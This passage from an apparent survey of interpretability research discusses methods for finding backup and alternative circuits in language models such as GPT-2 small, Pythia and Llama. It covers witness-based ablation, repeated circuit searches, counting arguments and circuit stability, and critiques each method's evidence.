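A researcher who doesn't know the primary components can't use CoAx. In *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues look for primaries and backups together. They ablate sets of components, and can also hold some later components at their original values. These are witnesses in the sense of Halpern's definition of actual causes. For a set $M$ and witnesses $W$, the noising effect becomes

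$$\text{NIE}_{M;W} = Y(a) - Y\big(a,\, M(a'),\, W(a)\big).$$

They call the average of such effects over many choices of $M$ and $W$ a *witness-integrated set effect*. In the earlier dormant backup example, noising the primary $P$ has no effect by itself, but it removes the output if the backup $B$ is either pinned at 0 or noised as well.

Noising the primary component while holding the backup at its original value identifies only the primary, which suits a researcher who wants to know what produced the answer. Noising both shows that the two matter together, so both are counted as partly responsible. This is more useful to a researcher who wants to disable the behaviour. When two inputs to an OR gate are both active, only joint noising reveals their effect, because holding the second input at its original value keeps the output at 1.

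The name movers in GPT-2 small behave much like $P$, which explains why witnesses moved them ahead of their backups in the previous section's group results.

#### How JuntaLearner searches

Estimating this average for every component would take too many runs in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' search method, JuntaLearner, instead learns which sets are worth testing:

1. Give every head an adjustable number, starting at zero, that controls how likely it is to be in a set.
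2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads by adding random noise to these numbers and taking the $k$ largest.
3. Noise each set on some prompt pairs, holding any chosen witnesses fixed, and measure the effect.
4. Use gradients to make heads from high-scoring sets more likely to appear again.
5. Reduce $k$ in stages, and finally rank the heads by the gradients recorded during training.

For GPT-2 small, the default set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 heads, they are 142, 71, 43, 21 and 7. Large sets are more likely to include both a primary and its backup, and small ones help separate useful members from the rest.

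That chance is low at first. If every head is equally likely, a given pair appears together in about 2% of the first sets in either model, and a given trio in about 0.2%. Training can raise these chances once it has found part of a group, but a large group in which no smaller subset has any effect would be very hard to find.

#### Kill and net scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *Kill* is the effect of noising the circuit divided by the effect of noising every head. *Net* is the kill score on the intended task, capped at 1, minus the average damage that removing the circuit does to the other tasks. A circuit must therefore be specific to the intended task to get a high net score.

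They averaged each score over a range of circuit sizes, giving small circuits more weight. These are the means over all 15 combinations of model and task:

| Method | Kill | Net | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and score | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Noising each head separately | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
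| EAP | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

The default settings were only 0.01 better than single-head noising on kill and net. The top row looks better partly because Vaidyanathan and colleagues used those same scores to pick the best of 24 to 76 settings for each combination. On GPT-2 small, the default was within a few hundredths of single-head noising and EAP on nearly every task. Its clearest advantage was on Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat the attribution methods on all three scores, averaged over tasks.

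The default settings also don't use witnesses. Pinning every available witness lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved net but reduced kill and faithfulness. One likely reason is that the evaluation pins nothing. If witnesses shift credit from backups to primaries, fewer backups will rank near the top, and those left out of the circuit can preserve the behaviour when the circuit is removed. So the reversal in GPT-2 small shows that witnesses can identify the primaries, but not that they help find circuits to disable.

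The evidence that large sets help is also modest. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores on all three models than testing single heads throughout. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated these differences with a statistical model of their training runs, and each difference was smaller than its standard deviation.

### Removing the circuit and searching again

The simplest way to look for an alternative circuit is to delete the one already found and repeat the search. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, did this in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. The task was to predict whether a sentence would continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a word like "storm".

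They used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit in each model with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. Then they deleted all of its edges, ran EAP-IG on what was left, and tested circuits of many sizes. The best faithfulness was below 0.0005 in every model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-scoring edges instead, the best faithfulness was between 0.016 and 0.056.

Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the original edges are necessary, but add that it doesn't rule out every kind of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear only with a different measure of success or different text, or it might need a much larger set of edges.

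A more basic limit is that the second search had little left to find. Ablating the top 20 edges and leaving everything else intact had already left faithfulness between 0.014 and 0.056, so the search was run on a model that could barely do the task. Some of the highest scores belonged to the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which supplies information to much of the network. A backup for a later step would probably need that connection too.

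The same problem arose earlier with testing completeness by removing a whole circuit. That test can find a second circuit that runs entirely in parallel, but not a backup that shares an essential edge with the first. CoAx removes only the primary components, which leaves the rest of the circuit in place so that such a backup can still function.

### Requirements, cost and unnatural states

| Method | What the researcher must know | Cost | Largest model tested | Redundancy it can find |
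|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising plus denoising | prompt pairs | about twice one search | GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) | components active together |
| CoAx | the primary components | two ablations per candidate; 6 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | active substitutes and dormant backups, unless they cover for each other |
| JuntaLearner | prompt pairs and the right and wrong answers | 14 to 16 minutes on Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | any group that the sampling happens to draw together |
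| Removal and new search | a first circuit | one more search | Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B | separate parallel circuits |

The two times for Llama come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. For scale, noising each of Llama's heads separately took Vaidyanathan and colleagues 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, JuntaLearner was two to eight times slower than noising each head. The main experiments with both CoAx and JuntaLearner ranked only attention heads, so they don't cover the later MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, which matter together but not separately.

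Testing more components at once also makes unnatural states more likely. On Llama, JuntaLearner starts by noising sets of 142 heads while the rest of the model processes the original sentence. Pinning a backup creates a different mismatch, in which the primary is missing but the backup doesn't respond. This combination may never occur on an ordinary input. The freezing test for CoAx has the same problem. Combining noising with denoising also mixes activations from two prompts, as does deleting thousands of edges before a new search.

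Gong and colleagues checked for some of these problems. CoAx sets heads to zero by default, but its AUC was still between 0.96 and 0.97 when they used mean values, resampled values or random noise of a similar size instead. Holding the normalisation scales at their original values raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result. They also weakened the name movers gradually. The backups' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% as the name movers lost a quarter, half, three quarters and all of their strength. If the backups responded only to an extreme state, we would expect a sudden jump.

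These checks don't settle whether a backup is a normal part of how the model works. Grant and colleagues warned that an intervention can mislead when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and a perfectly dormant backup is such a pathway by definition. The best way to find out is to look for ordinary text on which the primary component is inactive and the backup performs its function. Rushing and Nanda found evidence of this kind when they saw that the backup name movers sometimes move names in the intact model, but none of the four search methods involves looking for it.

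## Several different circuits for the same behaviour

Punzo and colleagues deleted a circuit and found nothing in the rest of the model that could replace it. Other researchers have left the model intact and searched for a second circuit, made of different edges, that passes the same tests as the first. They usually find one, and often many.

When several circuits produce the same behaviour, "necessary" is ambiguous. An edge is necessary *to a circuit* if the circuit fails without it, but the model may not need that edge at all. In a stronger sense, an edge is necessary to the behaviour only if it belongs to every circuit that passes the tests. Each input to an OR gate is enough alone, so the gate has two one-edge circuits with no edge in common, and neither input is necessary in this stronger sense.

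### Every circuit in a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues trained a small multi-layer perceptron to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one with everything else removed. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right.

The researchers then worked out which logic gates each circuit could be using. XOR can be built in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". On average, a circuit was consistent with 535.8 ways of assigning gates to its parts, for a total of about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network across all the circuits. There is no agreed rule for choosing between them.

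Some of the 85 circuits may contain others, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. A preference for small circuits would rule out the larger ones. It wouldn't narrow down the gate assignments, since hundreds of them can fit the same circuit.

### Two circuits with few edges in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. They used DiscoGP, the mask-learning method described earlier, which sets everything outside the circuit to zero. After finding one circuit $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

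$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the search is more likely to keep edge $e$. The second search may still use edges from $R$, but each one adds to the loss.

On the indirect-object task, this gave two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
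| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

"Accuracy" here means ranking the right name above the wrong one, so guessing would give 50%. The two circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges that appear in at least one of them. On grammar tasks and the Python documentation task, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

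Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap is small. But the circuits use mostly the same components. A includes 68% of the model's components and B includes 73%, with an overlap of 64%, so they differ mainly in how those components are connected. The search is also biased toward certain circuits. Without the penalty, two runs overlapped by 18.5%, more than ten times the overlap expected by chance.

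Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times with the penalty. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence that there is no common core. But the overlap could also be evidence for one, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, and the penalty discouraged sharing. Also, when Chen and colleagues ran only those 11 edges, the model chose the right name more than 90% of the time.

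The similarity of the circuits also depends on how strictly we define "the same behaviour". Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, the other mask method, with two losses. When the loss only required the circuit to pick the right name, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring the circuit to reproduce only a small part of what the model does.

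### A three-edge circuit

Starting from the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest set that still worked and found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7%. These edges form a single chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is a strange choice, because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary" in the intact model. The chain probably solves the task by counting names. With the edges to its queries and keys set to zero, the head can't tell positions apart, so it attends to all of them equally. If it still lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. If this is right, the three edges are sufficient for the task but don't describe how the intact model does it.

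Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| all three | 31.2% |

The table supports their conclusion that no single edge is indispensable. But cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so the first cut shows that the model can work without the chain. The damage from a second cut must come from something else that these edges do.

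The three edges were harder to replace as a set. Removing them from the circuits Chen and colleagues had already found lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that excluded them never produced a circuit above 80%. The search succeeded again only when the researchers separated the sentences by the order of the names, which makes the task much easier. If the repeated name always comes first, the answer is always the second name, so a circuit can get every sentence right without detecting the repetition.

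### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that large models should have many circuits for each task. Suppose four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the score of the right answer, and the model needs a total of at least 5. Then the first and fourth edges are enough, and so are the second and third, although the two pairs share no edges.

The general argument has four steps:

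1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed amount to each of $D$ numbers, namely the logits of interest on all the prompts. A circuit's output is then a sum over its edges.
2. If each edge adds at most $B$ to any number, the sums for circuits of $s$ edges lie between $-sB$ and $sB$. Dividing this range into steps of size $\delta$ gives at most $(\lceil 2sB/\delta \rceil + 1)^D$ cells.
3. A model with $E$ edges has $\binom{E}{s}$ circuits of that size. If there are more circuits than cells, two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their outputs differ by at most $\delta$. If there are enough more, two of them must also have little overlap.
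4. If the model's preferred answer leads by a wide enough margin, such small differences don't change it.

The first step is the most doubtful for a real transformer, because it ignores normalisation and assumes that each edge has the same effect regardless of which other edges are missing. That may be reasonable for a small change, but these circuits set about 96% of the model's edges to zero, and the interaction effects measured in GPT-2 small show that components depend heavily on each other.

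The counting argument also needs a very large number of edges, but GPT-2 small has only 156 in the simplified graph that the proof uses. Even if we divide each logit's range into just ten steps, the argument guarantees a match for the logits of two names on at most 22 prompts.

Two circuits in the same cell have outputs that match each other, but both could differ from the full model's. The theorem rules this out by assuming that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's. It also assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists, which the counting supports only when there are enough circuits. The argument makes it plausible that many circuits can pass the same test, but it doesn't show how many such circuits GPT-2 small has.

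### Are these circuits just backups?

Chen and colleagues say their result differs from backup heads and the Hydra effect because their circuits are all active when the model runs normally.

Their experiments don't establish this, because they tested each circuit with the rest of the model set to zero, and a dormant backup would pass that test too. In the earlier example, the backup $B = x(1-P)$ is off whenever the primary $P$ is on, but if we run $B$ alone with $P$ at zero, it switches on and produces the answer. The test therefore can't distinguish backups from mechanisms that normally run side by side. It also can't rule out that pruning leaves a set of edges that solves the task in a way the intact model never uses, as the chain through head 10.7 illustrates.

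The results for circuits A and B are evidence against two fully independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed A, 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained, but accuracy fell to 46.2%. If B worked independently in the intact model, it should still have performed the task. Either B needs some of the 96 edges it shares with A, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off. DiscoGP's penalty for incomplete circuits also makes this drop in accuracy likely.

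The two circuits could still be partly separate, as name movers and backup name movers are, but share a few essential connections. A better test would remove only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B and check whether the model still works.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Makou and colleagues, tests whether different circuits compute different things. The task was to copy a word from a sequence of random words. Each sequence contained five words, a target, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model had to predict the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture weighted by frequency. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC three times on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

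They measured how much the circuits overlapped. They also started with the edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and compared how much this helped on that condition and on the other four.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Benefit to other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
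| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same band had an overlap of only 0.385. Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less, but the edges that seemed specific to one band helped nearly as much in the others. About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three runs. Each circuit also worked almost as well on data from another run in the same band.

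A strict definition can easily miss what the circuits share. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions (the strict core) gave only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. We would expect this if the model has several interchangeable edges for some steps and each circuit keeps a few of them. The main parts of the copying mechanism were more consistent. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended to the target as induction heads do were in the strict core.

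Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. This is limited evidence of a shared computation, because the swaps worked best in the later layers, and in two of the models at the last layer. By then the stream may already contain the answer, and swapping it would transfer the answer however the model had computed it.

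Finding no difference is convincing only if the tests can detect one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLP blocks. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

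This is good evidence that Pythia copies rare and common words in much the same way. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The experiments don't cover differences between token positions, or between features inside a component. Makou and colleagues also leave open whether the model contains several independent pathways. They say testing this would require ablating several circuits together.

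### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The choice of which edges to leave intact can hide these differences. In *edge-level* evaluation, only the circuit's own edges carry clean activations. In *source-level* evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges stay clean if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head can send its output to 100 later components and the circuit includes one of those connections, edge-level evaluation keeps only that connection clean, while source-level evaluation keeps all 100 clean.

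The strict core in Pythia-1.4B had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M the difference was 22 points. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an edge set look nearly faithful even when the behaviour depends mostly on edges outside it. The strict core is incomplete, though, so these differences don't mean that every published circuit is overrated by this much.

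The claim that A and B are different circuits in GPT-2 small makes sense only at the level of edges. Both include about 70% of the model's components, so keeping all of those components' outgoing edges would restore most of the model in both cases.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz's second study tested a small group of neurons exhaustively, using questions that take two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" requires the model to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz chose 12 MLP neurons for each question and replaced their values with those from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

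Replacing all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tried every subset of the 12 and looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common but could each change the answer:

| Model | Cases where all 12 change the answer | Size of smallest subset that does | Cases with two separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
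| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1–6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1–8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1–7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

So the whole group of 12 is rarely necessary, and often two separate parts of it are each enough. But this doesn't require two mechanisms. The effects were close to additive, and the sum of single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin between the two answers by 1. If the margin starts just below 3, any three neurons can reverse it, so the 12 can be divided into four separate groups that are each enough. If it starts just below 7, reversing it takes seven neurons, and no two groups can be separate because any two groups of seven share at least two neurons.

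Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model's initial margin was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. This comparison is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cutoff after looking at some of the data, and the questions with high margins may differ in other ways. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the margin alone and didn't check what text the model generated.

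### Instability when the data change

Some of the differences between circuits may come from sampling noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treated a circuit as an estimate from a limited set of prompts and measured how much it varied. They used three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each, they drew 100 datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran a gradient-based search on each dataset.

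The average overlap was 0.561, which for circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their edges. With paraphrased prompts, it was 0.799. Part of the variation comes from the model itself. The exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-uniqueness. Even when a model has one best circuit, different small samples can yield different circuits. More data would help with this instability, but no amount would resolve non-uniqueness, where several circuits are equally good.

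Many of the circuits Méloux and colleagues found were also poor. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, different settings produced circuits of 3 to 12 edges that disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between poor circuits are weak evidence about whether the model has several good ones. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

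*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of resampling to provide a guarantee. The method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component is included in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and excluded if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method makes no decision and leaves the component out.

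To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose someone changes $r$ examples. A random deletion removes all of them with probability $p^r$, and in those runs the change has no effect. The vote for a component can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. It stays above one half as long as

$$r \le \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their usual settings for image models, changing one example could lower a 95% vote to 55% at worst, so $r = 1$. The majority verdict would stay the same, though a component at 55% would no longer meet the original 95% threshold. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run would raise $r$ to 59 but would require a large dataset.

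Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small. On the indirect-object task, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the later-year task with a shifted set of prompts, it needed 80% fewer edges. Many of the unstable edges were evidently unnecessary.

The guarantee covers changes to the dataset for one search method, and doesn't imply that the circuit is unique. If ACDC always tests the inputs to an OR gate in the same order, it will always keep the same one, and that arbitrary choice will look stable. If a method picks between the two inputs at random, each will appear in about half the runs. Neither will then be certified, and the circuit will be missing an input it needs.

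### Many mechanisms or many descriptions?

These results could mean that a model contains many mechanisms for the same behaviour, and each search finds one of them. Or the model could have a single mechanism with some interchangeable or additive parts, and each search selects a different set of those parts.

The second reading fits copying in Pythia better, because circuits with different edges had a large majority core and their remaining edges were useful across all conditions. It also fits Yavuz's neurons, since separate subsets of a nearly additive group can each cross a threshold. On this reading, an individual edge or neuron may be unnecessary even though the step it contributes to is necessary.

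The indirect-object circuits are harder to classify. The 11 edges they share and the model's failure without circuit A both count against many independent mechanisms. But the three-edge chain may solve the task by a different method from the rest of the model, so the successful circuits may not all describe the same mechanism. Chen and colleagues have shown that GPT-2 small's weights can produce the right answer in many different ways after pruning. To show that the model uses several of these ways at once, they would need to find two circuits that are both active in an ordinary run, and show that the model keeps working when either one is removed but fails when both are.
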